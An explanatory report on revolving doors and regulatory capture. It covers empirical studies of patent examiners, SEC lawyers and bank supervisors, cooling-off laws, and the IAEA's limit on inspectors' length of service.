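# Revolving doors between international technical bodies, national governments and the industries they oversee

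## What a revolving door is and how it could affect a regulator's judgement

The revolving door is the movement of people between a public body and the companies or governments whose conduct it judges. Inspectors, scientific advisers and bank supervisors often learn their trade in the industry they later oversee, and many go back to it. People disagree about whether these officials' past jobs, or the jobs they hope to get next, affect their judgement.

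A small American case illustrates most of the difficulty with revolving doors. In July 2007 a former employee of Island Operating Company, which operates oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico under contract, joined the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that then inspected those platforms. On 12 June 2008 someone at the company emailed him to say it would like to hire him. He replied that he was excited to come back and asked about a salary of $65,000. In August he resigned and returned to the company. According to the Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et al* (2010), he inspected the company's platforms four times after the talks began and recorded no violations.

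The four clean visits look bad, but they could be due to chance. He had found 16 violations in his 47 earlier inspections of the same company, about one for every three visits. At that rate, an inspector would still have roughly one chance in five of four clean visits, and a better chance if several of the 16 violations came from a single visit. Federal prosecutors declined the case.

The man plainly had a conflict of interest, meaning that a private interest could influence his official judgement, whether or not it did. Official definitions differ on how much weight to give to appearances. Sukayri (2017), in *Review of Mechanisms and Policies Addressing Conflict of Interest*, a study for the United Nations system's inspection unit, noted that the 2002 standards for international civil servants covered circumstances in which staff would "appear" to benefit improperly. The current definition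 does not mention appearances.

Capture is a much more serious charge. It means that a public body's decisions are consistently skewed towards the interests of those it oversees. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the industry must have intended this result and worked for it, since otherwise any rule that happened to suit a company would count as capture. Under what they call weak capture, regulation still does some good, but less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped or completely replaced the regulation. Four inspections by one man are too little evidence to establish either kind.

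### Who moves, and from what kind of post

People can enter a public body from industry, leave it for industry, or hold a role in both at once. The Gulf inspector did the first two within about thirteen months. Departures for industry are common. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate posts and found that more than half of their 12,869 firms had at least one who had worked in a US executive agency. A recent British example of overlapping roles is Matt Clifford, who stood down as chair of ARIA, a public research-funding agency, in September 2026 after joining Anthropic, a frontier lab (*Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, Stan, 2026). Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable AI models.

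The kind of post matters as much as the direction of travel. Staff on fixed terms know from the day they arrive that they will need another employer, whereas permanent staff can turn down every outside offer and still have a career. Some senior posts are temporary in practice, regardless of the contract. Transparency International UK's *Managing Revolving Door Risks in Westminster* (2024) cites a finding that over 75 per cent of new entrants to senior British civil service positions came from outside the service, and that they sought to return to private or non-profit work after four to five years.

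Part-time outside experts keep their main jobs. A university, company or government laboratory continues to pay them while they sit on a panel, so their roles overlap by design. One example is the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says its 40 members come from academia, the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations. They serve for three years from February 2026.

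Political and board appointees are few, but they decide what everyone else works on. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, studied the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of securities markets, and concluded that worries about its ordinary staff were largely misplaced. Staff there work together, and several levels of management review what they produce, such as a lawyer's draft settlement, so one person has little room to trade favours. Cox and Thomas see more danger in the people who lead the staff and set its agenda. How far their argument extends to other agencies depends on the work, because managers cannot review a fault that a platform inspector decides not to write up.

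### Why international bodies are a harder case

A technical body is an organisation whose authority rests on expert findings, such as inspections, risk assessments or model tests. A national body can often recruit from a whole domestic profession, but an international one may need people who can account for nuclear material or judge a new influenza strain. Few people in the world have these skills, and many of them already work for a government, a national laboratory or a manufacturer. Public bodies have much the same problem finding AI inspectors, who test or audit AI models or companies for them, because AI companies employ so many of the people who understand the models.

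Where staff expect to work next may also affect their judgement. The UN Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and they swear an oath to that effect, but it is harder to stop them thinking about returning home. Sukayri described how locally recruited officers at the UN Population Fund may be under pressure over a project in their own country while expecting to return to its civil service. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where staff normally face a seven-year limit, the ethics adviser takes into account that they must stay in touch with their field to remain employable. A definition of the revolving door that mentions only companies is too narrow, because the future employer with an interest in these people's decisions may be a government.

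Diplomats who sit on an organisation's governing body can also move the other way and join its staff. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, makes such delegates wait 24 months before hiring them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries outside the UN system, requires a 12-month wait, and applies the same rule to staff who want to represent their governments on its council.

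The largest difference between national governments and international bodies is enforcement. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, inflated the price of an aircraft lease in favour of Boeing, her future employer, and a court sentenced her to nine months in jail. Sukayri found that no UN organisation had the legal power to enforce restrictions on what people do after they leave, or any means of monitoring them. These bodies answer to no single court or parliament, and member states often write the rules. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that a plenary of all member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy at the UN's climate-science panel (the IPCC) and at the equivalent body for biodiversity. When governments set up the AI panel, they did not specify how it would arrive at its rules.

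National systems have gaps too. The OECD's *Post-Public Employment* (2010), a survey of 30 member countries, found that nearly all had basic standards for people leaving public jobs but that few had adapted them to at-risk professions such as regulators. In March 2026 the OECD reported that most countries had revolving-door rules but could track them more consistently.

### Four ways movement could change a judgement

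The usual suspicion is that an official who wants a job in industry will go easy on possible employers, either as a favour to one of them or to seem agreeable to all of them. Druyun's case is a crude example, and a more ordinary one would be an inspector who sees a fault and does not write it down.

Ambition can also make an official stricter. A company may hire a former regulator for their skill, and an official can show skill by bringing difficult cases and winning them. In *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia, Koh and colleagues (2015) call this the "human capital" hypothesis and contrast it with "rent seeking", their term for relaxing enforcement to win favour or contacts. Both hypotheses assume that the official wants to leave, but they predict opposite conduct. Proof that an official was looking for a job therefore does not show whether the official was stricter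 or more lenient. Emery and Faccio reviewed studies with findings in each direction and judged that the literature had reached no conclusive answer.

A regulator can share an industry's outlook without wanting a job in it. Larry Williamson, who managed the Minerals Management Service's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, told investigators that "we're all oil industry". Almost all his inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms, and some had been friends with industry people since childhood. One former inspector from that office had written in an email that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway", though he later denied ever neglecting his duties in return for a gift.

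*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives the fullest account of this mechanism. Kwak argues that officials more readily adopt positions that come from people they see as part of their own group, look up to, or know socially. He draws on experiments such as one in which trainee Swiss officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. The revolving door strengthens the effect because regulators and lobbyists are "the same people, only at different points in their careers". The experiments are good evidence that such trust exists, but they cannot show that it influenced any particular banking rule. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove it did, because a belief always has several possible explanations.

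A former official still knows the agency's methods and has friends there. Emery and Faccio point out that this could help a company get through red tape faster, without harming anyone, or could help it game the system. Gaming is the serious concern for inspections and tests, since a test is less useful once the company knows what it covers.

Defenders of movement between industry and government, however, say it brings in current expertise. Mary Kendall, the acting inspector general who released the Gulf report, wrote that her greatest concern was how easily inspectors moved between the two, but in the same memo she acknowledged that the agency relied on being able to hire people with industry experience. OECD officials similarly told Sukayri that their field needs constant renewal but that there should be some limit on coming and going. The prospect of a later job may also give officials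 a reason to build up knowledge while they are in office. Keeping out people with industry experience does the most harm where few others know the work, as is usually the case for an international technical body.

### The basic remedies

Most rules start with a declaration of interests, a written statement of the jobs, payments, shares and ties that could bear on a person's official work. Organisations differ on who can read it. The European Medicines Agency puts experts' forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them, according to Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). Few organisations check whether the forms are true. UN ethics officers told Sukayri that their financial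 declarations rely on an honour system, and UNESCO's adviser estimated that outside verification costs about $300 a form and covers about 3 per cent of forms.

Recusal means standing aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest. UN purchasing staff who receive a job offer from a supplier must report it and have no further dealings with that supplier. In 2008, the US Interior Department similarly required employees to get a written waiver before working on any matter that affected a prospective employer's finances. Such rules work only if somebody else knows about the offer. Investigators learned of the Gulf inspector's talks from his emails, after he had left.

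A cooling-off period bars people from certain work for a fixed time after they leave a post, and it can also apply to people arriving from industry. The IAEA's purchasing office does not let consultants evaluate a former employer for the first year after leaving it, and it bars its suppliers from hiring former agency staff in the same technical area for two years. Emery and Faccio offer some support for a period of about two years. They found that firms became more likely to win government contracts after hiring an official who had left the agency within the previous two years, but found no such gain from later hires. Their evidence concerns contracts rather than inspections, and an inspector's knowledge could stay useful for a longer or shorter time.

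UNICEF, the UN children's agency, lacks power over its former staff, but it partly makes up for this by requiring suppliers, in their contracts, to wait two years before hiring its former purchasing staff. In a few countries, companies have lost their eligibility for UNICEF contracts because they hired someone too soon.

The remaining tool is a limit on length of service, which the IAEA calls its rotation policy. These limits keep officials from becoming too close to the people they oversee and bring in people with newer knowledge, but they also mean that every official will eventually have to look for another job. The UN Population Fund addresses one version of this problem by barring its audit and evaluation directors from any later post in the fund, so that they have no reason to please its managers in the hope of getting one.

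None of these measures does much about a shared outlook. A form can record that an inspector spent years at an oil company, and a waiting period can delay their first inspection of it, but their idea of what a normal platform looks like will still come from working there.

### Telling movement from influence

Any case raises three questions: who moved, which decision could have changed, and what evidence shows that it did. The move is usually easy to establish from career records. The decision is harder to identify, because the person must have contributed to one that mattered to the other employer at the relevant time, and many accusations fail this test. Showing that the decision changed requires either a comparison, for instance with the same official's earlier record or with colleagues who stayed, or a document that shows the reason for the decision.

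Writers on regulation have often accepted weaker evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission, because such a body would come to take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only that Olney expected capture, and they write of capture claims in general that "Plausibility, however, lies quite a distance from proof". Statistical studies have a related weakness. Most of them show that an agency's decisions match what the industry wanted, as Carpenter notes in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), his chapter in the same book, but the two can also match because the public interest and the industry's interest coincide.

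Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture is stricter than the three questions. It requires an account of the public interest that evidence could overturn, and proof that policy shifted away from that interest and that the industry acted deliberately in a way that could plausibly have caused a good part of the shift. A single decision can fail the public without meeting this standard, so it makes sense to ask about the decision first.

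In the Gulf case, the exact date of the inspector's move is documented, and the decisions it might have affected are his four inspections. The evidence that his judgement changed is a short run of clean results, which could be due to luck. The evidence would be much stronger if a second inspector had visited the same platforms that summer and found faults that the first had not reported.

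## Patent examiners, securities lawyers and bank supervisors: what measurement shows

Some national agencies make thousands of similar decisions and record who made each one, so researchers can compare officials who left for industry with colleagues who stayed, or compare how one official treated different firms. Their findings differ on whether the prospect of a private job makes officials more lenient or stricter.

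### A simple model of the job prospect

Suppose an official chooses how strict to be, and call that choice *s*. The official earns current pay *w*. A private job would be worth an extra amount *G*, and the chance of getting it, *p*, depends on how strict the official has been. The official's expected career value is then:

V(s) = w + p(s) × G

The prospect of a private job encourages leniency if *p* falls as *s* rises, and strict, skilled work if *p* rises with *s*. The table gives an example of each case, with invented numbers. Both officials earn $100,000 and would earn $60,000 more in a private job.

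| Invented example | Chance of the job if lenient | Chance of the job if strict | Career value if lenient | Career value if strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | 30% | 10% | $118,000 | $106,000 |
| Lawyer | 10% | 25% | $106,000 | $115,000 |

Strictness costs the patent examiner $12,000 in expected value because firms that want approvals remember who refused them, but it is worth $9,000 to the securities lawyer, who deals with firms that like to hire whoever fought them hardest.

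The prospect of a private job can sway an official only if their decisions change *p*, the probability of getting one. An official who has a 50 per cent chance whatever they decide has no career reason to lean either way, so a count of departures proves little. The official and the firm also don't need to strike a deal. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, whereas officials can learn from past hires what sort of behaviour firms reward.

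Under the model, a cooling-off period could also improve one agency and weaken another. If it halves the value of the private job to $30,000, the examiner's reward for leniency drops from $12,000 to $6,000, but the lawyer's reward for strictness also drops, from $9,000 to $4,500. Both posts become less attractive to applicants.

The model leaves out conscience, professional pride and the risk of getting caught, which would stop many people from giving way for $12,000. It also treats all employers alike. But a real official may have reason to be strict in general and lenient with one firm, and the patent study shows how much this matters.

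### Patent examiners and the firms that later hired them

The US Patent and Trademark Office resembles the first hypothetical case. Its examiners decide whether to grant a patent and how much it covers. Most inventors hire a law firm to file the application, and these firms like to recruit former examiners, who can earn much more there. The cover sheet of each letter from the office names both the examiner and the firm, so each side knows who it is dealing with.

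In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million patent applications, filed between late 2001 and the end of 2015, to the examiners who decided them and the firms those examiners later joined. Examiners were 8.5 percentage points more likely to grant a patent to a firm that later hired them, even in the strictest comparison, which accounts for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success rate. In looser comparisons, the gap was as large as 11.9 points. The average grant rate was 63 per cent.

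A gap like this could arise innocently if an examiner came to admire a firm for its good applications, approved them on their merits, and then sought a job there. Examiners are unlikely to have picked easy applications from firms they liked, because the office assigns work within each specialist unit more or less at random.

Tabakovic and Wollmann tested in several ways whether better applications could explain the higher approval rates. They reasoned that an examiner who wants to work in a particular place will have several possible employers there, so they looked at firms that never hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the firm that did. Examiners were 5 percentage points more likely to approve these firms' applications too. Examiners also favoured their future employers more in years of strong private hiring, by an average of 16 points, compared with 7.4 points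 in weak years. It is hard to see why the quality of the applications that one examiner handled from one firm would follow the business cycle.

One test uses the location of patent examiners' colleges. People tend to take jobs near where they studied, and examiners chose their colleges before they decided any patents. Examiners who later left for law firms granted more patents to firms near their former colleges. Those who stayed at the patent office showed no such pattern, so loyalty to a home region does not explain it.

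The extra patents also seem to have been of lower quality. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often than other patents, and citations are a common, if rough, measure of quality. Examination normally adds about 65 words of limiting language to a patent's shortest independent claim, but examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the applicant's firm later hired them. Errors in the claims data make the word counts less reliable than the rest of the study.

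This is strong evidence that a job prospect changed official decisions, probably the strongest for any agency. But it covers a small part of the office's work, because only 7 per cent of applications went to an examiner who later left to practise patent law, and only some of those came from the examiner's future employer. The examiners who left were also good at their jobs in other respects. Overall, later patents cited the patents they granted 6 to 9 per cent more often than those their colleagues granted.

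Tabakovic and Wollmann do not argue that their results justify banning such moves. A ban might put off talented recruits, and the hope of a private job may make examiners work harder on everyone else's applications. Their data cannot show whether that extra effort outweighs the bias.

### Securities lawyers and the firms that defend against them

The second invented case resembles the SEC's enforcement division. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting, dating from 1990 to 2007. By the time the data collection ended in 2011, 31 per cent of the lawyers had left for private law firms. The paper is the manuscript of the 2015 article that contrasted "human capital" with "rent seeking".

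Toughness was hard to measure because 93 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement, and settlements can be tough or lenient. DeHaan and colleagues therefore looked at how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

As a group, the lawyers who left for law firms differed little from the rest. They won larger sums when the SEC collected anything, but their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The differences were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Moving from the middle of the range to the upper quarter in how often a firm does this was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood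 of charges against the chief executive, though the last result falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

deHaan and colleagues used a crude measure of specialisation, counting how often each firm appeared as a defender in their own sample. The median was one appearance and the upper quartile was two. In *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, Hayes (2015) considered how the study measured both job incentives and enforcement.

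Ability could also explain the result, since good lawyers win bigger cases and get better job offers. But deHaan and colleagues argue that good lawyers who left for other kinds of law firm should then have looked tough too, and they did not. They also allowed for education and experience. Still, specialist firms are probably better than others at spotting talent, so ability may account for part of the result.

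However, lawyers bound for specialist firms got weaker results on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC lawyers. Such firms may be paying for contacts more than for courtroom skill, which would reward leniency instead of strictness.

The study's larger gap is that it covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. The SEC does not publish the names of those it investigated but did not charge, so the data would not show a lawyer quietly dropping a case against a future employer's client. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this objection to The New York Times. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. To address the problem, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press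 coverage, where the SEC had less freedom to stay silent. They found no sign of leniency there, but these cases are a weak substitute for the dropped ones.

The study also covered lawyers who had moved the other way, from private firms to the SEC. In this smaller set of 195 observations, they were neither tougher nor softer than their colleagues. Regulators may, however, favour their own former employers. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports on research that found such favouritism, which faded over time.

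### Bank supervisors and the banks that hire them

Much of bank supervision is confidential, so researchers have had to use indirect evidence. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) collected 34,064 career histories of current and former US banking regulators from a professional networking site. They compared career moves between 1988 and 2013 with the number of severe public orders, such as cease-and-desist orders, that each agency issued in each state and year.

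Lucca and colleagues found that slightly more bank supervisors left for private employers when enforcement was harsh. They reasoned that fewer would leave at such times if supervisors were trading leniency for jobs. More people also joined the regulators when enforcement was harsh, and the estimated effect on arrivals was about six times the effect on departures. Lucca and colleagues suggest that people join an agency to learn complicated rules and later sell that knowledge. If so, officials may favour needlessly complicated rules.

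The evidence fits that account and others. A bank under a severe order needs people who understand the order, so departures might rise whatever the supervisors' motives. A supervisor could also be lenient with one bank while statewide totals moved in the opposite direction. Lucca and colleagues call their own test "admittedly naïve" for reasons like these. They cite more direct support from Agarwal and colleagues (2014), who found that more state regulators left for the private sector where they had given banks harsher ratings.

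Their figures on how long people stayed are easier to interpret. About 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 spent at least three years in regulation, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. Staff with advanced degrees left about two years earlier than others, a large difference given that the median stay was six years. Agencies already losing their best-educated staff had good reason to worry about any rule that made the work less attractive.

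*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined what happened to financial firms after they hired a former regulator. Emery and Faccio cite its finding that 31 per cent of 994 listed financial firms had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator.

Between 2001 and 2015, firms' share prices rose by an average of 0.6 per cent, relative to their industry, on the days they announced that they had hired former regulators. Investors evidently expected a benefit, which could have come from favours or from expertise. Shive and Forster found more support for expertise. In the quarter after a hire, firm-specific swings in share price fell by about 7.5 per cent of their average level, and firms borrowed less relative to their size. Neither change followed when a firm hired an executive with no regulatory background, or a former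 regulator from an agency that did not oversee it.

A firm that has already decided to take fewer risks may hire a former supervisor as part of the plan, so the hire need not have caused the drop in risk. Shive and Forster suggest that some firms were acting at their regulator's request. They also found little sign of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before and after a hire, but they could see only the actions that regulators made public. Lucca and colleagues note that supervisors usually deal with healthier banks through undisclosed letters and agreements, so a favour at that stage would not appear in either study's data.

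### Credit analysts and drug reviewers

Credit-rating analysts work for private companies, but they too sometimes take jobs with the firms they assess, in their case borrowers whose ability to repay they rate. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite a 2016 study by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, which found that analysts gave higher ratings to firms they later joined, by a modest tenth or so of a standard deviation. Kempf (2015) found a bias of about the same size in another group of analysts, but also found that these analysts were more accurate overall.

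The two findings are compatible, and they match the pattern at the patent office, where the examiners who left did better work in general but worse work for their future employers. According to deHaan and colleagues, an earlier version of the Cornaggia study found that analysts who joined a firm they had rated tended to be tough raters until their last year. An average over a whole career could easily hide a favour done in its final months. These results may not carry over to public officials, because investors can check a rating against what the borrower later does, but few people check an official's decisions like this.

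The only measurement for drug reviewers is a count. Bien and Prasad (2016), cited by Emery and Faccio, traced 55 medical reviewers who had assessed cancer drugs at the US Food and Drug Administration between 2001 and 2010. Fifteen of them (27 per cent) later worked for drug companies or consulted for them. That share is high, but it does not show whether those 15 had approved more drugs than their colleagues or had treated their future employers' drugs differently.

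### Do cooling-off rules change behaviour?

American states adopted revolving-door laws in different years. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) uses those differences in timing to compare states' electricity prices before and after adoption, with data from 1960 to 1996. State commissioners regulate what power companies can charge, so if the laws made commissioners less friendly to the companies, prices should have fallen.

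Prices for households and shops did not change. Industrial prices were between 5 and 9 per cent lower in the first four years after a law passed, and then the effect disappeared. These figures may overstate the laws' effect, because Law and Long's estimates also show industrial prices 3 to 4 per cent lower in the five years before the laws passed, although those earlier differences are not statistically significant.

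The laws made it harder for power companies to hire former commissioners, but large industrial users of electricity may have remained free to do so. In that case, the laws partly replaced one interested employer with another. Law and Long offer this as a reason why only industrial customers gained. They also suspect that the power companies found other ways to exert influence, such as campaign contributions, and that rising costs eventually forced prices up.

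The laws had a clearer effect on careers. Among 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005, those barred from working on their old cases had served about three years less than others and were 40 percentage points less likely to take a private job. The sample is small, and Law and Long advise caution. Their companion paper, *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (2011), found that commissioners in states with such laws also had less expertise.

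Senior federal officials may not contact their former agency on someone else's behalf for a year after leaving, but this ban applies only if their basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. The best evidence on federal officials comes from *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), which used records on 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021 to look for people whose pay stopped just below the threshold.

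The study found unusual clusters of salaries just below the threshold in 33 agencies. In those agencies, an estimated 49 per cent of staff responded to the ban, giving up about $6,400 in pay to stay under the threshold. The SEC provides a useful check because its staff were exempt until 2013, and its cluster appeared only after the exemption ended. Unlike career records, the study shows officials acting on the prospect of a private job while still in office, before anyone had hired them.

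It is harder to show that the ban changed how they regulated. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that agencies with clusters issued fewer rules and demanded less paperwork, but those agencies differ from others in many ways, and fewer rules are not necessarily laxer rules. Their comparison of SEC attorneys is more persuasive. When the ban reached the SEC, attorneys above the pay threshold, whose outside job options had just worsened, increased their enforcement activity relative to those below it.

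This may still be compatible with the finding that SEC lawyers with good private prospects were tougher. DeHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pushed after the SEC had filed charges, whereas Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured enforcement activity more broadly, among better-paid staff in a later period. A lawyer might start fewer cases and still fight hard in the ones that go to court.

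Kalmenovitz and colleagues also used their results to estimate the effects of other rules. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of people willing to work for the government by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing it would raise recruitment by 0.2 per cent and leniency by 1.7 per cent. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, but all are small, partly because officials can avoid the ban by staying below the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that better internal supervision might achieve more.

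A 2007 law barred US congressional aides who earned at least 75 per cent of a member's salary from lobbying their former employers for a year. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* examined staff records from 2001 to 2016 and found that aides moved below the threshold after the law passed. According to PoliSciData's summary of the version published in 2025, those who stayed below it, and so avoided the restriction, were more likely than similar colleagues to become lobbyists and earned more when they started.

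Waiting periods can also change who seeks office. A study of state legislators, described in a Cato Institute research brief, found that after a state imposed a waiting period, fewer new candidates ran and sitting members became more likely to seek re-election. By March 2025, 39 states had such restrictions for legislators. Elected politicians differ from inspectors, but both must decide whether to take a public job that limits their next one.

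### Why the findings differ, and how far they carry

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how an examiner treated a future employer with how the same examiner treated other applicants. deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another, so a lawyer who was tough in nine cases and soft in the tenth would look tough. If researchers had measured patent examiners only by the overall quality of the patents they granted, they would have concluded that the revolving door did no harm.

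The work also differs in that patent examiners have a great deal of personal discretion, while SEC lawyers share cases. A supervisor must approve a junior examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". SEC cases averaged 2.35 lawyers on the court record, and other staff had already investigated them. Cox and Thomas had this kind of shared work in mind when they played down worries about ordinary SEC staff.

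Visibility can encourage leniency or toughness, depending on who sees the work. A law firm can see which examiner granted its patent, but few others look. An SEC lawyer's results appear in court records and newspapers, where any employer can see them, so a large penalty helps show the lawyer's skill. A supervisor's private letter to a bank is visible mainly to the bank, so supervisors may behave more like patent examiners when writing these letters than their public orders suggest.

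Employers' interests also differ. A patent firm benefits directly from each approval because that is what its clients pay for. A firm that defends companies against the SEC sells knowledge of how the SEC works, and tough enforcement brings it more clients. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) likewise argues that whether revolving-door moves are desirable depends on the agency.

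None of these studies covers an international body, and similar tests would usually be impossible there. At the patent office's grant rate and the usual statistical standards, detecting a gap of 8.5 points would take roughly 475 decisions about future employers and as many about other firms. Few international bodies make that many comparable decisions, and many of their findings come from teams rather than individuals. A lack of statistical evidence against these bodies would therefore mean very little.

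The same way of judging risk does carry over. The risk is greatest when one person decides a matter that affects one possible employer, and when that employer can see the decision better than anyone else can. It is therefore usually higher for an inspector who decides alone whether to record a fault than for a member of a large committee that publishes its reasoning.

The model needs changing for international work. A government that hopes to employ an official later can want leniency for itself and severity for a rival, so a single scale of strictness can't describe the official's choice. And for staff on fixed terms, *w* stops on a known date, so the value of the next job is how much better it is than having no job.

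## The International Atomic Energy Agency and its limit on length of service

New professional staff at the IAEA normally have to leave within seven years. Some are safeguards inspectors, who check that governments are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. When their time at the agency ends, these inspectors may need a government, a state laboratory or a nuclear company to hire them.

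### What safeguards inspectors do

Safeguards are the legal agreements and technical checks through which the agency verifies what countries do with nuclear material. In 2022 they covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 188 countries, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office. The 1970 non-proliferation treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards.

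An IAEA recruitment notice for inspectors starting in early 2024 describes the work. Inspectors travel for about 100 days a year. At a nuclear plant they audit the operator's records and compare them with what the government has reported to the agency. They take samples, service surveillance equipment, and check that the building matches the design the government submitted. Back at the office they join a group that evaluates everything the agency knows about a country. With experience, an inspector may become a country officer, who coordinates that evaluation and helps draft its conclusions.

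The agency asks applicants for at least five years of relevant experience, preferably in the nuclear field, so many recruits will have worked for organisations that it inspects. A Board of Governors made up of 35 member states must approve each inspector's assignment.

An IAEA inspector has less room to hide a problem than the Gulf platform inspector had. Laboratories analyse the samples, colleagues review the country as a whole, and by the end of 2022 the agency was receiving data from 1,782 unattended sources, such as surveillance systems and electronic seals, at 159 facilities. But an inspector still chooses what to examine closely on site, and colleagues in Vienna cannot easily review observations that nobody recorded.

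### How the limit works

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute commits it to keeping its permanent staff "to a minimum", and the staff rules put this into practice through fixed-term contracts. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Staff Tenure Policy* (2021) describes these rules and compares that agency's own limit with those of similar organisations. A new professional at the IAEA normally gets a three-year contract, then two more years if the IAEA still needs them and their work is good enough. In exceptional cases the Director General can extend this normal five-year tour of service by up to two years, for a maximum of seven. Support staff face no such limit.

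Staff can stay beyond the limit if they receive a long-term appointment. This gives a professional another five years, and the agency can then renew it until retirement. Under the rules, managers must consider whether the post needs continuity, whether the person's performance has been excellent, and whether their expertise will remain useful for as long as they are likely to stay. An advisory panel discusses the candidates twice a year, and the Director General decides.

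Staff can also leave and return, because the seven-year limit applies only to continuous employment, and a gap of more than a year breaks that continuity. Under a 1993 notice, staff who won an unrelated post in another division also started a new tour, but the staff rule that IRENA reproduced in 2021 counts continuous professional service in any job.

### Why the agency has a limit

The IAEA's recruitment page, *Professional staff*, explains that the limit on length of service lets member states get their nationals back with expertise gained at the agency and gives the agency a steady supply of people with fresh knowledge.

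*Review of Management and Administration in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (Zhang and Inomata, 2012), a study for the UN system's Joint Inspection Unit, identifies several other benefits of the limit. Newcomers from laboratories and nuclear plants help the agency's staff stay as technically qualified as the national experts they deal with. Regular vacancies let the agency change its mix of skills and hire more women and more people from under-represented countries. The agency may also find it easier to deal with weak performers when their contracts run out.

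Neither account mentions capture, the danger that a long-serving inspector will grow too close to a government or a plant operator. The clause in Article VII gives no reason. Its drafters in the 1950s may have had independence in mind, but the agency does not defend the policy on that ground. The IAEA counts sending staff home to national institutions as one of the policy's aims, whereas most regulators see the revolving door as a side effect of hiring experts.

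Separately, the agency moves inspectors between its operations divisions, which cover different parts of the world. According to the IAEA recruitment notice, these moves broaden inspectors' experience, promote a shared culture and "ensure impartiality is maintained". Inspectors leave the officials and plants they have come to know, but they keep their jobs and have no need to impress an outside employer. However, these moves do not bring in people who have recently worked at a reactor, which the limit on service is meant to do.

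### How many people the limit removes

The limit has many exceptions. Zhang and Inomata reported that 39.5 per cent of professional staff held long-term appointments in October 2011. Successive Directors General had kept the proportion below an informal ceiling of 40 per cent. In the Department of Safeguards, which employs the inspectors, 54 per cent of the 419 professionals had long-term appointments, compared with 29 per cent or less elsewhere in the agency. The department also employs analysts and technical specialists, so the share among inspectors could differ.

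About 9 per cent of professional staff left in 2011. Some 5.1 per cent retired, 2.1 per cent left when their contracts expired and 1.5 per cent resigned. Zhang and Inomata concluded that rotation had removed less than 3.6 per cent of professional staff, or fewer than 34 people. This is an upper limit because it attributes every resignation to the policy. Only about 20 people left because their contracts expired, although some of those who resigned had probably found a new job before their contracts ended.

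The Director General approved long-term appointments for 40 to 50 people in a typical year. Unless many of these were renewals, more people avoided the limit each year than left because of it.

The limit could produce arbitrary results. Zhang and Inomata heard of two equally competent colleagues, both needed by the agency, one of whom received a long-term appointment while the other had to leave. Nobody gave a convincing reason. The reviewers accepted the policy but urged the Director General to apply the written criteria strictly and document each decision. Unexplained decisions are unfair and could also weaken independence, since staff who hope to stay may try to please whoever they think controls the choice.

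The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2011) forecast that 307 people would leave through retirement or rotation within seven years. The agency expected to issue 550 vacancy notices in that time, and one post can fall vacant more than once. Zhang and Inomata misread the number of notices as the number of departures, and also reported that 550 of the agency's 950 regular professionals would leave.

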